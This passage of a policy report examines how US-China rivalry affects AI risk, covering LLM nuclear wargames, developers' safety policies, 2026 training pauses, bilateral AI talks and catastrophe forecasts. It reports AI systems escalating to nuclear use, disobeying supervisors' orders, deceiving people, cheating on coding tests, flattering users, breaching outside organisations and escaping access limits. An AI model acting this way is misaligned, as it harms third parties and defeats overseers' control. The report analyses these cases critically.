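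Because RAND's games begin after something has gone wrong, even hundreds of them cannot show how often a race leads to a crisis. Players also know they will not face the consequences of their advice. Some may recommend an attack they would never order, and others may be more cautious than a president under pressure from voters and generals.

### Early experiments with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had the same model play all eight imaginary countries. Discover's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack* lists the models tested as ChatGPT-3.5 and 4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat. The countries could send messages, build trade links or reduce their forces, but also launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. Another AI system described the consequences of each move.

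All the models escalated early on, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation overall, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or even a nuclear strike. An average can hide this danger, because an adviser that recommended a nuclear strike in one crisis out of 200 would look peaceful in most tests.

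*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Some models were more aggressive than others, and their aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked them to imagine a discussion among the players or simply to state a decision. The models failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences, so they were a poor substitute for particular people.

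Lamparth and colleagues' findings are mixed, though later writers have sometimes simplified them to say that language models are more aggressive than experts. The study has an advantage over most of the others because people played the same game as the models.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

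On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides moved at the same time.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels and how often it beat the other models with and without a deadline.

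| | Tactical-use level or higher | Strategic-threat level or higher | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

The figures for tactical use may be too high because Payne counted every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards. Two of the higher actions are threats to destroy cities, which a model could make without firing anything.

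No model ever made a concession, even a symbolic one, although eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up. The most conciliatory action they took was to return their forces to their original positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all choices. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made opponents back down. After an action at the tactical level or above, the other side de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time.

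A side reached all-out nuclear war only three times in the 21 games, twice by accident. Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to represent technical failures and unauthorised acts. Gemini chose all-out war once, while GPT-5.2 twice chose something less and the program raised its choice to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, takes its title from this ratio. Even if the games were a random sample, one deliberate choice in 21 would be compatible with a true rate of deliberate all-out war anywhere from about 0.1 to 24 per cent.

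The program imposed the accidents, with a probability of 5 to 15 per cent for each nuclear-level action. At 10 per cent, a game with 15 such actions has a 79 per cent chance of at least one accident, however careful the players are. Some press coverage misunderstood this, including Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, which took the presence of accidents in 86 per cent of games to mean that the models had gone further than their own reasoning justified.

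### What the deadlines did

GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often in games with a deadline. It reached the tactical level in all eight of these games, compared with one of the six without a deadline. It won three-quarters of its matches against other models when there was a deadline, but lost to every other model when there wasn't. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, and an accident turned this into all-out war. Claude escalated about as far in both kinds of game, but did much worse when both sides faced a deadline.

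If the deadlines caused this change, a model that seemed safe in a test without a deadline could be dangerous in a real emergency. But Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. Two of the four scenarios with deadlines also threatened the player with annihilation or the overthrow of its government.

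The other two scenarios give the deadline explanation some support. One was a contest over mineral deposits and the other a standoff over a strategic territory, and GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in both, though neither threatened its country's existence. In the mineral scenario, the rules for winning could also explain this. Whoever held more territory on the last turn won everything, so a player slightly behind had nothing to lose by gambling. A better test would run the same scenario twice and change only the deadline.

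### How the rules encouraged escalation

A side gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent, and it won outright if it gained enough. The models had no access to the numbers behind this rule, but they did have access to the territorial changes after each turn, so they could have inferred that escalation worked.

The instructions encouraged escalation too. In one scenario, Payne told each side that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced total annihilation. In another, he mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons but said all options must be considered when the alternative was national destruction. In the alliance scenario, he said backing down would cause allies to defect.

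The rules also weakened the main reason not to start a nuclear war. A game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. If only one side did, it could win. A real attacker would have to fear retaliation. Payne's results are therefore weak evidence that language models would ignore deterrence when retaliation was almost certain.

The choice of model clearly matters as well as the rules, since the same rules produced a long, quiet game when GPT-5.2 played itself and a short, violent one when Claude did. Payne suggests that the models lack the fear that held leaders back in the Cuban missile crisis. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar whom Jacobs quotes, thinks the models may not understand what is at stake in the way people do. But no people played Payne's game, and a person given the same instructions, with nothing real to lose, might use nuclear weapons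 too.

War on the Rocks calls Payne's work thoughtful and more careful than most of the headlines about it. *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), a blog post, relays a broader objection from the nuclear specialists Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that observing models in a simulated crisis does not serve the purpose of a wargame. People hold wargames partly to learn how they themselves think under pressure, and a general does not get that experience from reading a transcript of two chatbots.

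### Whether other experiments agree

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute, and expected similar escalation. In the original version, before League and Dawson raised the stakes, the countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war over several turns. This shows that putting language models in charge of nuclear weapons does not always lead to war, but it does not refute Payne's result, because the setting was different.

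Other researchers have varied the wording of the prompts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) starts with a basic version of each crisis and then adds sentences that describe a threat to national survival or draw attention to a particular nuclear option. The rest of the crisis stays the same, which makes the effect of the added wording easier to see.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English and examines whether the cultural associations of another language might encourage restraint. Its full title suggests asking in Japanese. If the language of the question can affect a model's advice on using nuclear weapons, a government should not treat that advice as a settled strategic judgement.

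*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple measures to the design of an earlier wargame experiment, and escalation fell substantially. Neither measure required technical changes to the models. At least some of the aggression in such games therefore comes from how researchers set them up, and a government could reduce it in the same way.

### From advice to war

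Payne does not expect governments to let chatbots launch missiles. He told Axios that the models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). His experiment therefore suggests a less direct danger than that of an automated launch system like the Soviet "dead hand".

The effect of bad advice depends on how often leaders follow it. Suppose an AI adviser recommended a nuclear strike in half of all severe crises. If leaders followed that advice one time in 100, it would cause a strike in one crisis out of 200; if they followed it one time in ten, one in 20. Wargames played by AI models can provide evidence about what an adviser would recommend, but they cannot show how often leaders would accept the recommendation or whether they would have ordered the strike anyway.

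Competition could make leaders more likely to accept AI advice. Zhao and Payne both expect commanders to rely more on AI when they have very little time, such as after a missile alert. A government that believed its rival was using AI to decide faster might also feel unable to wait for its own experts to agree. James Johnson, a security researcher at the University of Aberdeen, warns that AI systems on opposing sides could amplify each other's responses. He also thinks AI might strengthen deterrence by making threats more credible, although in Payne's games even nuclear strikes rarely made an opponent back down.

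### Why bad advice is not misalignment

The models in Payne's games mostly pursued the goal he had given them, which was to lead a country through a crisis in which backing down would be disastrous, so their aggression is not a clear sign of misalignment. If a government gave an AI system the same goal and it recommended a nuclear strike, the advice could be catastrophic even though the system was doing what the government had asked.

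The models' deceptions are not clear signs of misalignment either. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but once it turned to nuclear weapons, it often went further than it had announced. It was deceiving an opponent in a game that allowed bluffing. If a system deceived the government it was working for, that would be much stronger evidence of misalignment.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could help cause a nuclear war without any hostile purpose, by reinforcing leaders' psychological blind spots, speeding up escalation or providing more information than anyone could absorb in a crisis. Some of these effects could occur even if everything the systems reported was true.

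Disobedience is closer to misalignment than the aggression in Payne's games, which might have been what a supervisor wanted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The models also deceived people without being told to, and better reasoning did not solve the problem. A model can disobey because it misunderstands an order or gives too much weight to an earlier one, so the experiment does not prove that the models had dangerous goals of their own.

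Researchers could distinguish the two faults by changing the instructions. If a model stopped recommending a strike once they told it that avoiding nuclear war mattered more than winning, its earlier advice probably reflected the task they had set. If it understood the new instruction and still recommended a strike, the fault would lie in its judgement or its goals. The models that escalated less in *Managing Escalation* suggest that clearer instructions can prevent some bad advice, but they would not reliably protect against a system that was hiding its goals.

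GPT-5.2's restraint shows how correcting one of the two faults can worsen the other. In the games without a deadline, it avoided escalation even while it was losing. Payne suspects that the cause was training in which people reward answers they consider helpful and harmless, though he cannot prove it from outside OpenAI. A government that wanted to win would complain that the model was pursuing its developer's goal instead of the government's. If engineers corrected this by making the model completely obedient to its user, it would be better aligned with that government but might be more likely to recommend a nuclear strike.

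## Whether rivalry has weakened safety in practice

AI companies would hurry to beat each other even if China had no AI industry. The US-China rivalry adds to the danger of misalignment only if it makes developers less careful than commercial competition already does, for example by discouraging the US government from regulating them. Most of the evidence is about companies, because they publish their safety policies and test reports, and governments rarely explain why they did not pass a law.

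### Signs of corner-cutting

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until 2024, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that competition has already made developers less careful. He cites system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. By 2025 these described outside testing that lasted from a few days to a few weeks, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. OpenAI, for instance, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

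Brundage accepts that testing has become quicker partly because companies have got better at it. But he argues that if this were the only reason, they would be fixing a larger share of known or easily found faults before release. As examples of faults left unfixed, he cites coding assistants that cheated on programming problems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much.

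It is hard to tell how much competition had to do with the GPT-4o case. OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. It released the model anyway because trial users liked it, and it had no specific test for flattery. A company afraid of losing customers might well put users' approval ahead of testers' doubts, but a monopolist could have made the same mistake. Companies also release models more often than they used to, with smaller changes each time, so some releases may need less testing.

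Brundage makes a similar argument about security. RAND researchers found in 2024 that the leading companies were years away from reliably withstanding a sophisticated state attacker, although the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Good security is expensive and slows research, so a company competing on speed has reason to put it off. Rivalry between states makes weak security more dangerous because it gives China a stronger motive to steal the companies' work. But a company that really believed it was in a national race would also have a stronger reason to protect that work.

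The companies' policies are better evidence that competition affects safety decisions. Brundage notes that by 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written that they might relax their safeguards if other developers did.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

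Competition clearly influenced this change, since the new condition is about competitors. It's much less clear that competition with China did, because Anthropic's closest rivals are American, and a company worried only about OpenAI and Google would have had the same reason to rewrite the policy.

One defence of the change is what Tan calls the saviour premium: if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most powerful systems. But a promise to pause matters most in a close race, because a company with a long lead risks less by pausing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is also most dangerous when the lead is small, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue.

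Anthropic may have weakened its promise without making its models less safe. To show that the change reduced safety, someone would have to find a case in which the company would have paused under the old policy but continued under the new one.

### China as a reason not to regulate

Rivalry between states could affect safety most directly through politicians who cite China when they oppose regulation, as Mike Johnson and Ted Cruz have done. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related argument in November 2026. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), paraphrases him as saying that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Anyone who accepts this argument will see delaying a model for safety testing as dangerous in itself.

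President Trump's objections to regulation are partly about money. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He would have that reason to resist regulation even if China were far behind.

Arguments about competition with China have not always prevented regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the 2024 safety bill that Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against, but he said he objected because it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a narrower law requiring developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law on advanced AI takes effect in January 2027.

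National politicians have done less. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still asking how many more warnings Congress needed before it regulated the industry, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government broadcaster Voice of America. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Fear of China probably contributes to the delay, but so do lobbying and a general dislike of regulation. Nobody has shown that a particular federal safety law would have passed without that fear.

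### The pauses of 2026

Competition has not always overridden caution, since two leading companies voluntarily stopped work in 2026. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's wider pause in September, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved its next model.

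| Company and month | What it held back | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier kinds of training for several weeks, and outside tests of hacking ability | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
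| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with tools | An agent had got past limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests |

These decisions put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 on 30 September while OpenAI was holding back its own most capable models. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against a simple link between competition and carelessness, because the company found a fault and acted on it before the public had the model.

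But three of the four decisions followed a failure outside the laboratory or a breach of its limits, so they show only that a serious incident can outweigh competition for a while. They don't show whether competition helped cause the incident. METR's finding about the Hugging Face breach concerned the agents' motives and didn't settle whether OpenAI would have contained them better if it had hurried less. A senator and the Federal Trade Commission were also investigating OpenAI, which gave it reasons to stop other than conscience.

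The August pause was also short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, although it had classified the model as its first to reach a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI restricted access to the most dangerous abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Amodei called for slower development in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept them too. Neither company promised to slow down alone. This suggests that competition discourages them from slowing down, since a company that could do so without putting itself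 at a disadvantage would not need its rivals to slow down too.

A sceptic could answer that a general slowdown would suit the leading companies, and that calling for one requires no sacrifice. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, trails them, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

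Some people who worry about misalignment still want the United States to race. Aschenbrenner wanted the country to have a lead so that it could use part of it for alignment work, and thought that a two-year lead rather than a two-month one could be decisive. Anthropic's revised policy applies similar reasoning to a company by making a pause depend on having a lead.

By September 2026 Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. That would shrink the American lead unless China slowed down too, which is presumably one reason he also wanted international cooperation. Bessent's argument sounds similar, but he wants the lead as a defence against China, and in his November remarks he did not suggest giving up any of it for safety.

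The argument works only if there is a lead. Trump says the United States is ahead by a lot, and Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. Kahl and Mitre say the best Chinese models are only months behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. Brundage expects that, by default, other countries will stay close behind by stealing models, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to run and adapt them.

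The leader must also be willing to use up its lead, and the American lead over China does not belong to any one company. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but only one month ahead of its nearest American competitor. It could stop for only one month before losing first place, even though China would need nine months to catch up. It could use the other eight months only if its American competitors stopped too. That would require an agreement among the companies, which might break antitrust law, or an order from a government that says the United States must stay ahead.

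Finally, the rival must not speed up. The table shows how long a nine-month lead would last, with speeds measured relative to the leader's usual speed.

| The rival's speed | If the leader stops completely | If the leader continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the standard | 18 months | Indefinitely |
| The standard | 9 months | 18 months |
| One and a half times the standard | 6 months | 9 months |
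| Twice the standard | 4.5 months | 6 months |

A rival that copied the leader's newest model would erase the whole lead at once, whichever row of the table applied. The extra months are also useful only if researchers can learn how to align the next system by studying the current one. If they can discover the more dangerous system's faults only after building it, pausing beforehand gains them little.

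The best argument for American chip controls is that slowing the rival makes the lead last longer. But the rival might respond by attacking. Katzke and Futerman explain why a lead long enough to be useful for safety may also be long enough to frighten the rival, and pausing would give the rival more time to act. The leader would have to convince the rival that it did not plan to resume racing after the pause.

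### How China has responded

Besides rejecting a slowdown, China is trying to escape American control over its supply of chips. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export restrictions, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that the latest measures have slowed some Chinese models. Alibaba says it is training its next model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told Congress he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

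China's commerce ministry has also warned of countermeasures against the new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could resume its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had agreed to keep exporting these minerals until late November.

So far, China has responded to the American effort to stay ahead with substitutes and trade threats. It has not attacked an American laboratory, and there is no sign of a crash programme for superintelligence. The chip export controls seem to be lengthening the American lead for now. In the longer run they may make that lead harder to use, because once China makes enough advanced chips of its own, the United States can no longer slow China down by withholding them. Brundage adds that two separate supply chains would make the world's computing power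 harder to track and give the two countries less reason to negotiate.

Competition has not stopped Beijing from considering safety rules of its own. It has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, although these controls would also protect Chinese secrets.

### Whether an incident could become an international crisis

Nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July breach of Hugging Face before OpenAI regained control of them. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is an American ally, so neither had much reason to suspect an attack by the US government.

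The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such an accident would become a crisis only if the victim traced it to the other country, took it for a deliberate act, and retaliated before anyone corrected the mistake.

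The timing of the Hugging Face breach shows how difficult that correction could be. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital and Beijing had called Washington on 16 July, an American official could have sincerely denied American involvement, then had to retract the denial four days later.

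Officials may also have decided in advance to blame China for AI attacks. According to Frudd, Bessent said in November that any attack using AI came from Chinese models, although agents from an American company had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. A government that believes this is likely to treat the next unexplained attack as Chinese.

Brundage describes a faster route to disaster, which he calls a flash war. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. In a flash war, automated systems on both sides would respond to each other so quickly that they did serious damage before any human understood what was happening. He warns that a hotline could be too slow unless governments had prepared for such an emergency. But a flash war requires both sides to have let machines respond to attacks without human approval.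 If a person has to approve the response, people have days to develop doubts after an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

An accidental attack of this kind would involve both of the dangers that competition creates. A misaligned system would cause the first harm, and hostility between the two countries could turn it into a war. The same accident between friendly countries would probably be settled through an apology and legal action, so the rivalry would account for most of the added risk.

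Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The distinction might help investigators, since a civilian mark on an agent would suggest an accident. It would be weak evidence, though, because a government could use a civilian system to disguise an attack.

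### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first talks on the risks of AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement, and neither government announced a second round before President Biden left office.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the talks resumed in September 2026, during the two countries' eighth round of trade consultations, in the United States. Despite the article's title, this was the first AI dialogue only within the trade framework. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Bessent led it, whereas diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks. Trade officials can offer each other more than diplomats can, but the arrangement ties safety to disputes over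 tariffs and chips.

Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue in Washington a few days later and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to hold another round of talks, which the Americans expected by November and the Chinese expected in November.

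Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments did not say which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what they would tell each other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger a report. He thinks each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and would then need technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

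Such a channel would not prove that an incident was an accident, since a government that had ordered an attack could use it to deny responsibility. The channel would be more credible if the two sides already knew something about each other's safety practices. Brundage suggests joint safety research, laboratory visits and advance notice of major new models. He thinks there is room for agreement because neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI.

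Bessent said before the November summit that he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would address misalignment more directly than a hotline, which helps only after something has gone wrong. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, Gilad Abiri went further and proposed discussing what developers must do before releasing a system. If both countries imposed similar requirements, it would be harder for either to claim that safety rules would let the other win.

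After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. This goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi spoke of working together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

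The leaders' meeting was separate from the next round of the AI dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both governments had confirmed the round for 27 November, and Caixin still described it on the 24th as due that month. It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th, and no result is known. The two governments had still agreed to the incident channel only in principle, and had not publicly defined an incident or named an office on either side.

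Experts had expected little from the November meeting. McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, while Sisson thought that even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in December. The trade truce between their countries lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it collapses, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs and chips.

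## How large the added risk is

Rivalry between the United States and China gives AI developers a reason to hurry and each government a reason to suspect the other. Estimating how much risk this adds requires comparing the chance of catastrophe with and without the rivalry. Forecasters have published many estimates of the danger from AI and from war, but nearly all of them are for the world as it is, with the rivalry.

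### Forecasts about AI

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some of these researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 1,321 answered. Their median was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

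The question set no deadline and did not specify how the disaster would happen. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. This was higher than the median for the broader question, although it should have been no higher, because the broader question covers every disaster that the narrower one does. Different people answered the two questions, but the wording probably mattered too. Competition could easily change such estimates by no more than rephrasing the question does.

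In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) to estimate how likely several dangers were and try to persuade each other. The table gives their median estimates up to 2100.

| Outcome | Experts on that danger | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
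| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.6% | 0.07% |

The experts thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons both to kill a tenth of humanity and to kill everyone. The superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone, but about half as likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

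Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in three rounds that let the experts read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6 per cent for competition between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

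These figures are high partly because the threshold is low. Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The categories also overlap. Dangerous capabilities could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, and a rushed release could lead to any of these. Adding 21.5 to 16.6 would therefore count some disasters twice.

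Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts about a future with practical safety measures. The experts put all 24 risks above 5 per cent in that future but only five above 10 per cent, and competition was not among the five. By their estimates, such measures would cut the risk from competition from 16.6 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent. This comes closer than the other surveys to comparing two futures, but the one with safety measures would still include rivalry.

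Some individuals give much higher figures. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent, though the cited statement gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's figure assumes an unrestrained race, showing how much risk racing adds would require a comparable estimate for a restrained one.

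Risk estimates depend as much on who answers as on what they are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the discussion began at a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a slightly altered version of Grace's question fell between 40 and 60 per cent. People who attend an event about extinction are more likely than most to expect it.

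Kauk put Grace's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent. When prompted for a primary cause, they gave loss of control 88 per cent of the time and an AI race 10 per cent of the time. Each model could give only one cause, but a developer that lost control of a system because it was hurrying to beat a rival would fit both descriptions, so racing's share of the answers doesn't measure its share of the risk. Kauk also warns that the answers probably echo the models' training data, including published surveys.

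### Forecasts and base rates of war

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates from 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent.

Early in 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported that about 40 per cent of the 357 strategists it had surveyed expected a world war within ten years. That figure is a share of people, not the probability of a war. For example, if those 40 per cent each put the chance of war at 60 per cent and everyone else put it at 10 per cent, the average estimate would be 30 per cent.

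History gives no single base rate either. The political scientist Jack Levy counted 64 wars between 1495 and 1975 with a great power on each side, or about one every seven and a half years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next decade is about 74 per cent. But the only such war to begin since 1945 was the one in Korea, and it counts only if China was a great power then. If we leave Korea out and apply a standard formula for events that have not yet happened, 81 years without such a war imply a chance of about 11 per cent over the next decade.

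Which figure is better depends on whether war became less likely after 1945. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the record of wars alone could rule out luck. Nuclear deterrence is a good reason, separate from that record, to think that more than luck was involved.

Most great-power wars would also fall far short of a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population. Stephen Clare, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2023, put the chance of a direct war between great powers this century at about 45 per cent, of one at least as bad as the Second World War at about 10 per cent, and of one that causes extinction at about 1 per cent.

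Much of the danger may also come from a few weeks, which an average over a century doesn't show. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even". Nobody can check that estimate, but if it was right, and the AI rivalry had a 10 per cent chance of causing another equally dangerous crisis, the rivalry would add between 3 and 5 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war.

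### Why the figures cannot be ranked

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in a thousand from nuclear war. Ord was estimating the chance that humanity would permanently lose its long-term potential, so the figures don't show that AI is a hundred times more dangerous than nuclear war. A nuclear war that killed half of all people would be a catastrophe by this report's definition, but Ord's estimate would exclude it if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

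The estimates also cover different periods. A steady risk of 5 per cent per century is about 0.26 per cent over five years. Saeri and colleagues give a risk of 16.6 per cent over five years for competition, which at a steady rate would exceed 97 per cent over a century, and few of their experts can have meant that.

Overlap is harder to correct. A researcher who answered 5 per cent in 2023 may have been thinking partly of a nuclear war that AI had helped to cause, so adding a separate figure for nuclear war could count it twice. The same researcher probably expected companies and governments to keep competing. If so, competition already accounts for some of the 5 per cent, and nobody can tell how much.

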